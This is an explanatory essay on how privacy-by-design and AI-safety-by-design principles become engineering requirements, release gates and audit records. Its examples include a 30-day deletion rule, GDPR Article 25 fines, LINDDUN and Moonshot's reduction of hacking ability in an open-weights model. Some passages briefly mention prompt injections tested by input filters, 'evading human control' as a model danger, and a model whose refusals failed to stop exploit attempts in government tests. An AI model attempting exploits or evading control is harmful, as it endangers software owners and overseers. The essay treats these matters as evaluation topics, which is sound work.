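# Privacy by Design and AI Safety by Design as Engineering Requirements and Automated Release Checks

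## Principles, requirements, gates and records

Privacy by design is the principle that engineers should build protection for personal data into a system from the start. AI safety by design applies the same thinking to the harm that an AI system could do. Both are general statements of what a system should respect, and neither includes a test. Two engineers can agree with another such statement, "Collect only the data you need", and still build quite different systems.

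Software teams usually put a principle into practice through a requirement, an acceptance criterion, a gate and a record, in that order. For example, the owners of a web shop may hold the principle that it should not waste its customers' time. The team turns this principle into requirements. "The product page loads" is a functional requirement, because it describes something the system does. "The product page loads within two seconds" is a non-functional requirement (NFR), which is roughly a requirement on how well or within what limits the system works. An acceptance criterion sets the measurement and threshold that decide whether the shop meets the requirement, such as at least 95 of 100 test loads over a simulated mobile connection finishing within two seconds. A gate is a check whose failure blocks a change or a release. Here, a script runs the 100 test loads whenever someone changes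 the page and rejects the change if more than five are too slow. The record contains the date, the timings and the exact version of the page tested.

A gate can run correctly and still enforce the wrong thing, because each step from principle to gate involves a decision that the previous step left open. The principle of respecting people's time doesn't specify a two-second limit, so someone has to choose that number. Someone also has to choose the test conditions, and a team that tests over an office connection instead of a mobile one will pass pages that should fail.

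### From a commit to a release

Many software gates run inside continuous integration (CI). Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, describes CI as a practice in which every team member merges changes into a shared codebase at least daily, and an automated build that includes tests verifies each merge. A developer copies the mainline, the current shared version of the product, edits the code and its tests, and runs the build locally. Before merging, the developer fetches colleagues' latest merged changes and builds again, because two changes that work separately can break each other. In Fowler's example, a colleague has moved some logic out of a function and into the code that calls it, so the developer's new call, which lacks that logic, fails.

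After repairing the call, the developer saves the change as a commit and pushes it to the mainline. The push triggers a CI service, which fetches the new code onto a separate machine, builds it and runs the tests again. A single failing test fails the build; in Fowler's words, "99.9% green is still red". A version that passes can move to a test environment that copies the live one, and then to release.

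In this account, the CI service runs its build after the push. A failed test can hold up the release, but the faulty change is already in the mainline and the team has to repair it at once. Many teams instead run the checks before merging. Developers keep the change on a separate branch and open a "pull request" to merge it, and the hosting service blocks the merge until the checks pass.

### Four mechanisms that people call gates

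The check on each code change is the most mechanical of the gates. On GitHub, a service for hosting code, a team can protect a branch and list the checks that every change must pass before it merges. How much this blocks depends on the settings. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" counts as passed, anyone with write access can set a check's status unless the team ties that check to one particular app, and by default the rules do not apply to administrators. A team can change the last two. If it doesn't, administrators can merge changes that have not passed the checks, and anyone else with write access can mark a check as passed.

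A check on each model or prompt version catches changes that ordinary code tests can miss. An application that relies on a language model may behave differently after someone swaps the model or rewords the prompt (the instructions the model receives with a request), even if the rest of the code is unchanged. Most software testing also assumes that the same input gives the same output, but a language model can answer the same question in different ways. One cause is that the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely fragments at random. A test that compares the answer with a single expected string will then reject acceptable answers that are worded differently.

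The usual way around this is to score many answers and set a threshold for the share that must be acceptable. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) applies this method to a company's internal marketing assistant. On every merge to the main branch, a script runs a bank of test questions on the new build and computes five measures. These include the share of safety tests passed, which must reach 95%, and the share of answers that cite evidence when the question calls for it, which must reach 80%. If all five measures meet their thresholds, the build goes forward. If any falls below 70% of its threshold, the system rejects the build. Otherwise, the build waits for an engineer to review it. The 70% rule is lenient on safety, because 70% of 95% is 66.5%, so a build that failed 30 of every 100 safety tests could still go to an engineer instead of being rejected.

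Fowler's rule that one failing test stops everything does not work here. A pass means that failures were rare enough on the questions in the bank, and a build whose true safety rate is close to 95% may pass one day and fail the next without any change. Teams have to account for false passes, where a gate lets through a system that misses the requirement, and false blocks, where it stops a system that meets it.

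In a human release decision, a person must approve a finished build before it reaches users. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a common form: a team names up to six people or groups as reviewers, and the release waits until one of them approves. The team can turn on a rule that prevents whoever started the release from approving it. By default, administrators can bypass all of these protections. Such a bypass is a waiver, a decision to release despite a failed gate. Some teams record who granted a waiver and why, while others keep no record. Reviewers approve a release with a click, and the mechanism doesn't require them to read the test results first.

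A runtime control is a rule that the system enforces while it runs, such as a filter that refuses harmful requests before they reach the model. People also call these filters gates, but they don't block releases, and their failures affect real users. A release gate can test a runtime control in advance. Maiorano's safety measure partly does this by counting how often the assistant's input filters correctly handle harmful requests and prompt injections, which are inputs that covertly add their own instructions.

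Whatever the mechanism, its result is worth little later on unless someone can tell which system it concerned. Fowler asks that a team be able to rebuild last year's product with last year's compiler, and for that reason always refer to a particular version of a component and never to "the latest". With learned models the record needs more, and three terms recur:

- A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, so that anyone who starts the generator from the same number gets the same sequence.
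- A model version is a label for one exact set of learned weights, the numbers that training produced, as opposed to a product name behind which the weights may change.
- A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes.

### A 30-day deletion rule from start to finish

Suppose a company stores the messages that customers send to its support desk. The principle of storage limitation applies. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, as quoted in *The principle of retention limitation* by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. The article does not specify a number of days, and neither does the UK version of the law. The UK regulator, the ICO, tells organisations that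 the period is up to them and depends on how long they need the data.

Someone at the company therefore has to choose a retention period. The support team says it settles nearly all complaints within three weeks, and the lawyers want a margin, so the company requires the system to delete every support message within 30 days of receiving it. Most of the principle's meaning that gets lost on the way to an automated check is lost at this step. Whether the company needs the messages for 30 days, for ten, or at all is a matter of judgement, and no later step will revisit it.

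The acceptance criterion is that zero messages have an age *t* − *a* of more than 30 days, where *a* is the time the message arrived and *t* is the current time. The team still has to decide when the period starts and which copies count, and companies decide differently. In OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the period starts when the user deletes a chat. The company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the chat's link to the account or must keep the chat for security or legal reasons. Some deleted files may stay in backups for up to 30 more days. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook policy that allowed 90 days for a deletion to finish, with a few large ones taking longer, and then up to 90 days in backups.

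Two gates suit the support desk. One checks the retention setting in each code change and fails if the value is above 30 days. The other puts a message dated 31 days ago in a test database, runs the deletion job and fails if the message is still there. Checks like the first are so easy to write that a ready-made one exists for the opposite rule. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS CloudWatch log groups retention set to less than 365 days* documents a scanner rule that flags any log on Amazon's monitoring service that a team keeps for less than a year, because investigators may need old logs after a security incident. If the support messages also end up in such a log, the company's 30-day setting will pass its own gate and fail the security vendor's check. Someone has to resolve this conflict between privacy and audit before either check is much use.

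Neither gate will find a store that nobody thought to list, and such omissions are common. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, most of them engineers at Facebook, studied 70 new "edge types" that 40 Instagram developers created over a few months in 2019. An edge type is a kind of link between stored objects, such as the link between a photo and a person who appears in it. For a time the developers could create these links without specifying what should happen to them on deletion, and they handled deletion for only 20% of them. In a separate sample, from parts of Facebook where the tooling required a deletion instruction, an expert reviewed 334 instructions and found 97.6% of them correct. The first figure measures how often developers remembered deletion, and the second how often they handled it correctly once asked, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the gate. But omission was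 plainly the larger problem, and a compulsory field removes it.

In daily operation, a runtime control deletes the messages. Many databases offer automatic expiry, but setting it to 30 days on DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, would miss the requirement. A background process removes expired items, typically within a few days of the deadline according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, though longer delays are possible. AWS's *Working with expired items and time to live (TTL)* warns that until then, programs reading the table will still see these items unless they filter them out. A gate that checks only the setting would falsely pass even if messages were still in the table on day 32. The team can set the expiry to, say, 20 days and count overdue messages every night.

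The record then consists of the commit that contains the setting, a hash of the configuration file, the results of both gates and the nightly counts. It should include only the counts, not the deleted messages themselves, since keeping copies would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The record provides what engineers call traceability, which means an auditor can follow the principle to the requirement, the test, the result and the exact system that the team tested.

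An outside authority can still override all of this. In May 2025, in a copyright case, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), though in October the company was still holding some user data from April to September. In the support-desk example, an order like this would push the nightly count above zero without any software malfunction, and the right response would be a written waiver with an expiry date.

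Even so, the 30-day rule loses little on the way from principle to record. Every message has a date from which anyone can compute its age, so the check can cover all the messages instead of a sample, and repeating it on the same data gives the same result. The main loss is the argument about whether 30 days was the right number, which the company can write down beside the requirement. Few principles of privacy and AI safety can be checked against something as simple as a date on every item, and "collect only what you need" and "do no harm to the user" are two that cannot.

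## Privacy by design as a principle and a legal duty

"Collect only the data you need" is hard to check because someone first has to decide what the system needs. The data protection authorities of the Netherlands and Ontario, Canada, tried to determine this in a 1995 joint report on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are technical means of running a service with less personal data. The Dutch authority, the Registratiekamer, produced the second volume, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), with a Dutch research laboratory. It divides an information system's work into five processes: authorisation (deciding what a user may do), identification and authentication, access control, auditing (logging what the user did) and accounting (charging for it). For each process, the researchers asked whether the system has to know who the user is.

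The researchers concluded that identification and authentication, access control and auditing do not require the user's identity, because an account number or a pseudonym is enough. Hotel guests, for example, get into the pool by showing a room key, which proves only that they are guests. Authorisation and accounting sometimes do require an identity, for instance when a visa applicant has to prove their nationality with a passport, or when someone misuses the service and has to answer for it personally. The researchers proposed an "identity protector", a component that keeps the user's identity away from the parts of the system that do not need it.

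The field is older than the report. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* points out that the cryptographer David Chaum was publishing designs for anonymous messages and untraceable payments in the early 1980s, and that the report covers only the separation of identity from use. But that narrow scope made the report practical, because an engineer can write down yes or no for each of the five processes, which most later versions of the idea don't allow.

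### Cavoukian's seven principles

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, extended privacy by design from technologies to business practices and physical infrastructure. Her *Privacy by Design* (2009) set out seven principles, three of which imply a test, at least in part.

| Principle | What it asks for | Does it imply a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive not reactive | Prevent invasions of privacy before they happen | No. A team can prove that it held a review, but not that it foresaw the right problems |
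| Privacy as the default setting | People who do nothing keep their privacy | Yes. Open a new account, change nothing and inspect the settings |
| Privacy embedded into design | Make privacy part of the core system, not an add-on | No. An add-on can behave in exactly the same way |
| Full functionality | Serve privacy and other goals together, without unnecessary trade-offs | No |
| End-to-end security | Protect data from collection to timely destruction | Yes, once someone has chosen the protections and the deadline |
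| Visibility and transparency | Operate as promised, subject to independent verification | In part. A tester can compare behaviour with the promise |
| Respect for user privacy | Put the individual's interests first | No. A tester can find a notice, but not establish that it is "appropriate" |

The default-setting principle comes closest to containing its own acceptance criterion, although someone still has to list which settings count as private. A company can satisfy the transparency principle more easily by promising less. The full-functionality principle is the least useful to an engineer because it rejects the trade-off between privacy and other goals. Cavoukian, writing for Standards University, called the view that privacy must give way to security or business interests "both false and misleading". She is sometimes right, but the support-desk company still has to choose whether to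 keep its logs for 30 days or a year, and the principle gives it no basis for choosing.

Cavoukian presented a longer version of the principles as a framework from which others could develop detailed audit criteria. Regulators supported the principles in their existing form. Privacy commissioners from many countries endorsed them in a 2010 resolution, and according to Cavoukian's office, in 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy by design one of its three recommended practices for protecting online privacy.

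### The objection that the principles are too vague

In 2011 the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that engineers could not build from principles like these. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a talk on this work, Diaz says the principles "remain vague and leave many open questions". The three researchers proposed data minimisation as the starting point and tried it on two systems. EDRi's *Commission workshop on Privacy Enhancing Technology* reports a separate objection from a business representative, who remarked that only engineers think law is simple enough to implement in technology.

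The first was an electronic petition. The organiser has to know how people voted but not who they are, so the system hides their identities. The second was a road toll that depends on where and when people drive. The toll company has to know who the driver is to send a bill. Apart from that, it needs only the amount to bill (Troncoso, 2017), so the design hides the driver's location.

PrETP, a toll system that Troncoso and colleagues published in 2010, shows how this can work. A unit in the car records the route, computes the price of each stretch and sends the company the total. If a driver covers 12 km at 10 cents per km and 8 km at 25 cents per km, the company sees the €3.20 owed but not the individual stretches. To guard against tampering, the unit also sends a cryptographic commitment for each stretch, which the company can't read and the driver can't change afterwards. The company can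 check mathematically that the committed prices add up to the total. Roadside cameras photograph some of the cars, and the company asks those drivers to reveal the contents of the commitment for that place and time, which a driver who left out the stretch can't do.

The two systems minimise different data, so one general check would not suit both. A rule that the server stores no names suits the petition but would needlessly block the toll system, while a rule against storing locations, which suits the toll system, would let through a petition that lists every signatory. The team therefore has to settle the purpose and the architecture before it can write the test. For the toll system, the requirement might then be that the server receives a location only in answer to a roadside check, which a script can test. Diaz is wary of turning the method into a general checklist, because a company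 could tick every item and still leave some of the risks in place.

Minimisation also gives little guidance on the data a system does need. The toll company still holds names and bills, and drivers may want to see or correct them, or know who else has them.

### Strategies, threats and objectives

The Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman set out eight strategies in *Privacy Design Strategies* (2014). Four concern the data: minimise, hide, separate and aggregate. The other four concern the organisation's dealings with people and regulators: inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. In the toll system, the company minimises data by receiving only prices, hides them by encrypting the connection, separates data by leaving each route in its own car, and aggregates by billing once a month. It informs drivers about what the unit records, gives them control by letting them inspect and dispute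 bills, enforces its privacy policy through access rules, and demonstrates compliance by keeping evidence. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014), from ENISA, the EU's network and information security agency, brought these strategies to a wider audience as part of an inventory of methods.

LINDDUN, a method from KU Leuven in Belgium, works from the opposite end. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through its system and asks at each point which of seven kinds of threat apply. The name is an acronym of the seven:

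- Linking: someone connects two pieces of data about the same person, even without knowing who it is.
- Identifying: someone works out who the person is.
- Non-repudiation: a person cannot deny having done something.
- Detecting: someone learns that a record exists, such as a file at an addiction clinic, without being able to read it.
- Data disclosure: someone learns the content of the data.
- Unawareness: people do not know what happens to their data.
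- Non-compliance: the processing breaks the law or the organisation's own policy.

Non-repudiation can be a security requirement in one system and a privacy defect in another. A bank wants proof of who ordered a transfer, but the same kind of proof endangers a whistleblower. According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of disclosure and non-compliance and tend to overlook the other five types of privacy threat.

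The US standards institute NIST applied the LINDDUN threat categories to a system that handles genomic data. For the step where a laboratory sends a sample to a technician, NIST's *Question 2* finds that linking is the only relevant threat. If colleagues know that the technician works on a particular disease, sending the sample there links it to that disease. NIST also gives reasons for dismissing the other threats. For example, identification is unavoidable because the workflow has to keep the sample tied to its donor. This is a good model for a record because a later reviewer can disagree with a specific reason. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) considers LINDDUN mature but found drawbacks when using it for GDPR assessments. Its *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024) proposes a modified set of categories that focuses on people's rights and freedoms.

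NIST's *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) also names three objectives for what a system should be able to do. Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management to Assist Agencies* quotes them in full. Predictability means that individuals, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about personal data and what the system does with it. Manageability means being able to administer data in fine detail, including changing it, deleting it and disclosing only some of it. Disassociability means processing data or events without connecting them to people or devices beyond what the system needs to operate.

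Manageability is the easiest to test because a script can delete one customer's phone number and confirm that the rest of the record remains. Disassociability can be tested once someone has decided what the system needs, as in the toll example. Predictability depends on what people assume, which can only be learned by asking them.

ISO 31700-1 (2023), an international standard on privacy by design for consumer products, contains 30 high-level requirements. They cover a product's whole life and include risk assessment, privacy controls and preparation for data breaches. The standard leaves the choice of method and technology to the organisation. EN 17529, a European standard published a year earlier, takes the same approach, with requirements for manufacturers and service providers.

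The criticism that the seven principles were vague was fair, and these methods address much of it. An engineer who works through LINDDUN will identify specific problems in a specific system. But none of the methods sets a threshold, such as how much linking is too much.

### A secure database that should not exist

Herrmann (2016) noted in a presentation on privacy by design that an information system can be perfectly secured while its processing of personal data is illegal. Suppose the app of an online shoe shop records every customer's location once a minute. The shop encrypts the data, gives two employees access, logs everything they do and never suffers a break-in. The database passes every security test, but it should not exist, because the shop needs only a delivery address and has no use for the locations.

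Information security protects data against people who have no permission to read, change or destroy it. Privacy also concerns what people with permission do with the data, and whether the organisation should hold it at all. Brooks and colleagues illustrate this with smart electricity meters, whose detailed readings can reveal when a house is occupied and which appliances are running. Some communities opposed the meters mainly for that reason, and less because they doubted that the utilities could keep the readings safe. This harm comes from the system working as its owners intended. Security work can also harm privacy, as when a company monitors its staff's computers for signs of attack and learns about their private lives. According to the AEPD, a common mistake in privacy threat modelling is to consider only data breaches and other losses of confidentiality.

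Secrecy also differs from privacy. The shop's database is secret from everyone outside the shop, but the customers have lost what Herrmann, quoting the legal scholar Charles Fried, calls "the control we have over information about ourselves". People can also give up secrecy without giving up privacy. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that when someone agrees to make personal data public, other organisations still need their own legal basis for using it.

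A release gate that checks encryption and access rights would therefore pass the shoe shop's app. To stop it, the team would need a list of the data that the app may collect, with a purpose beside each item, and a check that fails if the app collects anything else. The check can't evaluate the purposes, so the app would still pass if someone had listed "location: to improve the service".

### Article 25, clause by clause

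Since May 2018, data protection by design has been a legal duty across the EU under Article 25 of the GDPR. The duty applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Companies that only make software for others are not directly subject to it, so a controller that buys a product has to assess the risks itself and switch off any function that lacks a legal basis.

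Article 25(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, covers data protection by design. It requires the controller to implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures", such as pseudonymisation, that put principles like data minimisation into practice "in an effective manner". These measures can include staff training as well as software. The duty applies both when the controller decides how the processing will work and during the processing itself, so a review before launch is not enough, and systems older than the GDPR must comply too.

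The same paragraph lists what the controller must take into account: the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people's rights and freedoms. This could look like permission to do little when protection is expensive. The EDPB reads it more strictly:

- The state of the art refers to technology available on the market, and it moves. A measure that was once adequate can stop being adequate. For an automated gate, this means that a threshold can go out of date without any change to the code, so it needs a review date.
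- Cost includes time and staff as well as money. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but cost is not a reason to do without an effective one. It follows that a company that can't afford any effective measure has to change its plans for the data.
- Risk requires a fresh assessment for each processing operation, covering how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. Standards and best practices can help with this but do not replace it.

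The second paragraph covers protection by default. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who has access. Personal data also must not, by default, become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, a rule that is already close to a test. The third paragraph lets controllers use an approved certification as part of their evidence of compliance.

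Legal scholars have criticized Article 25 much as the computer scientists criticized the seven principles. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, predicted that the provision's flaws, including weak incentives, would limit its influence on how people develop systems. Dewitte quotes Ari Waldman's harsher 2020 verdict that vague language leaves Article 25 "meaningless".

Recent reforms have done little about this. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend several GDPR articles but not Article 25. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a duty to the UK GDPR for online services that children are likely to use. When choosing their measures, these services must consider how best to protect and support children and take into account that children's needs differ with age. Like the original text, the new duty does not specify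 any measure or threshold.

### Metrics, reasons and fines

Article 25 requires measures to be effective, and the EDPB expects controllers to document their measures and be able to demonstrate that they work. It suggests using key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable values that show how well the controller meets its data protection objectives. Its quantitative examples include rates of false positives and false negatives, fewer complaints, and faster responses when people exercise their rights. KPIs can also be qualitative, such as expert assessments or grades on a scale. Instead of using KPIs, a controller can explain why it judges a measure to be effective.

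This is more flexible than a gate, which needs a number or at least a yes or no. That flexibility helps when assessing something like the clarity of a privacy notice, where an argument from user interviews may be better evidence than a readability score. It also lets the controller choose the KPIs by which it is assessed. Some KPIs are easy to misread. Complaints may fall because the service improved, or because the company moved the complaint form to a page that is harder to find. Response time is more reliable, since every request has a date of arrival and a date of reply, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reply.

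Regulators have found Article 25 definite enough to enforce with large fines. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million for breaching Article 25 and for other infringements. During the second half of 2020, TikTok had set the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 to public by default, so anyone could view what they posted. An automated release check for this is simple to build. A script creates an account for a 14-year-old, posts a video and tries to open it without logging in. But TikTok had designed the accounts to be public, and a team that took its requirements from that design would have written the test to expect a visible video.

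The same regulator fined Meta €265 million in November 2022, entirely for breaches of Article 25. Facebook and Instagram had features that let people find their friends by uploading phone numbers or email addresses. Outsiders submitted phone numbers in bulk and matched them to profiles without breaking into anything, and data on about 533 million users ended up online. A functional test would have passed, because the feature did find people by their phone numbers. A limit on how many numbers one account may look up would have been easy to test, but someone at Meta first had to anticipate that a user might look up millions of them.

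## AI safety by design and what it adds

Privacy by design has Cavoukian's seven principles and an article of EU law, but "AI safety by design" has no single founding text or list of principles of comparable standing. People use the phrase for three kinds of work with separate histories: hazard analysis from safety engineering, design duties for online services, and safeguards that developers build into an AI model's data, training and deployment. The tests a team would have to pass depend on which of these it is promising.

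### Three uses of the phrase

Hazard analysis is the oldest of the three. Before building a system, engineers of aircraft and chemical plants work out how it could hurt someone and change the design to prevent that. One common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. For a self-driving car, the team names a loss, such as an injured pedestrian, and a hazard that leads to it, such as a car moving too fast to stop for someone in its path. The team then draws the control loops, including the software that sends braking commands and the sensors that report back. For each command, the team asks what happens if the software fails to send it, sends it when it shouldn't, sends it at the wrong time or ends it too soon.

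The last step is to look for causes. The software may brake late because it keeps reclassifying the object ahead. Such reclassifying contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Engineers can then require the car to start braking for any object in its path within a set time, whether or not the software has identified the object, and test this in a simulator.

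Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes a similar approach in its standard for government AI systems. Its 148 criteria include requirements for agencies to analyse harms, to build in mechanisms for prevention, detection and intervention, and to test safety measures by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a part to see whether the protection works. The standard recommends but does not require tests in which people attack the system as an adversary would, so its required tests suit accidents better than misuse.

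Online safety is mostly about misuse, meaning harm that people do to each other through a service, such as grooming and harassment. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began its Safety by Design initiative in 2018 and based it on three principles: the provider's responsibility, users' empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. A typical measure stops adults from messaging children they don't know, and a script can check it with two test accounts.

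In April 2024 two US non-profits, the child-protection group Thorn and All Tech Is Human, applied the phrase to generative AI. Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the non-profits' commitments on preventing child sexual abuse, which cover how companies develop, deploy and maintain models. They promised, among other things, to keep abuse material out of training data and to stress-test their models. Thorn and its partners also warned that a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography can combine the two, so developers should keep them apart.

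These commitments are hard to turn into an automated release check because in many countries it is a crime to create such images even for a test, so a developer can't simply prompt the model for them and count the failures. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal route for authorised testers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main AI law, the Act now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

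The third use concerns the model itself and how its developer offers it. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and then filter inputs and outputs or restrict who gets access. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "upstream" safety because it covers dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as bomb-making instructions or evading human control. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which judges a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Engineers can restrict these conditions and test the car within them. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't do this, since other people will decide what to use it for.

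### What changes from privacy to safety

Data protection law protects the people whose data an organisation processes, but a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car needs protection whether or not the car's maker holds data on them. *Regulating AI by Design*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, explains that the EU's AI Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as democracy and the rule of law. The Act also places most of its technical requirements on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, whereas Article 25 of the GDPR binds the controller.

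Privacy and safety also involve different kinds of harm. The shoe shop that recorded its customers' locations was wrong to hold the data, even if nothing further happened. Safety work is mostly about events, such as an injury, a break-in or an unjustified job rejection. A safety requirement therefore tends to limit how often such events happen, and one clean test run is weak evidence that a system meets it.

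A privacy team can usually list the personal data in its system, although the Meta case showed that listing the ways to abuse that data is harder. In AI safety, how completely a team can list the hazards depends on the kind of work it is doing. The companies that signed the Thorn commitments know exactly which images they want to prevent. The car's engineers can list most hazards if they restrict where the car drives. The developer of a general-purpose model can't be sure its list is complete, because training can produce abilities that nobody intended.

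The two principles can also conflict. *Regulating AI by Design* gives the example of a hospital that wants an AI system to assess the risk of heart attacks. Symptoms differ between men and women, so a tool that doesn't know the patient's sex may miss cases. An engineer trying to minimise data might delete that field without asking why it is there. The GDPR permits the use of data that the purpose requires, so recording the safety reason beside the field largely resolves the conflict.

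Some systems can't meet the requirements under any design. *Regulating AI by Design* concludes that if a university cannot build a scholarship allocation tool that avoids unlawful discrimination, the right design measure is not to build it. A release gate is a poor way to reach that conclusion because it runs only after the university has paid for the tool.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so examining the parts one at a time cannot establish it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, whose legs and software would each have passed a test against their own specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required,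 and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about AI in March 2024, in an essay titled *AI safety is not a model property*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on the situation in which someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks the facts about that situation. A phishing email can read just like an ordinary marketing email, and what makes it malicious is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives.
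3. People who want to misuse a model control what it receives. They can leave out their purpose or split a task into innocent-looking pieces.
4. So nobody can make a model safe by working on the model alone, and defences against misuse belong mainly outside it, for instance in the filters of email services.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted a comparison between AI and computers, in which nobody expects a manufacturer to build a computer that can't be used for bad things. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* makes the same point with a harmless system. If an app can only display "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", its users are safe from whatever else the model inside could do, because an engineer restricted the outputs.

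The first three premises are hard to dispute, at least for phishing. It follows that a test of the model alone can't show that every use of it will be safe, but the conclusion also claims that changing the model achieves little, which doesn't follow. If a model can't design a working weapon, for example, the user's hidden purpose no longer matters much. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects similarly that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

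Some experimental evidence supports this reply. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still largely lacked knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about it, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, so the system around the model still matters.

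The argument for outside defences also holds only if a responsible party runs the system around the model. Snover's app is safe only as long as its operator keeps the restriction. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without any filter, so nearly all the remaining protection comes from what the developer did to the model itself.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

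In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce a dangerous ability in its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, finding and exploiting software flaws, before publishing the model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model carries out tasks. The ability improved steadily as Moonshot scaled up that training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for solving tasks. It removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

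Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the predecessor, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

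The cuts therefore had only a small effect. Without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and they reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who downloads the weights can make more than three attempts. The effect was probably small because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. By contrast, knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

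Whether K3.1 Pro should have passed a release gate depends on the acceptance criterion. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model meets that aim because, by Moonshot's account, it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under a stricter rule that it must not exceed a rival's open model, the released version would have passed and the version without the cuts would have failed, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two. Both versions would have failed by a wide margin if the rule had been to stay at K3's level.

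Moonshot's criterion is also relative, so it loosens whenever another developer releases a more capable model. If every developer used it, each could keep matching the leader's capabilities as they rose without failing its own release check. An absolute limit wouldn't change with other developers' releases, but someone would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and defenders use the same ability to find flaws in their own software.

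Refusals would not have been a good substitute for the cuts. When the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at NIST tested K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. K3 was limited mainly by its ability, reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. A closed service can withdraw a model after a false pass, but Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

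The case supports a weak form of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Moonshot reduced a dangerous ability in the model itself, so everyone who downloads the weights gets the weaker version. But this did not make the model safe, and organisations still have to fix their vulnerable software.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

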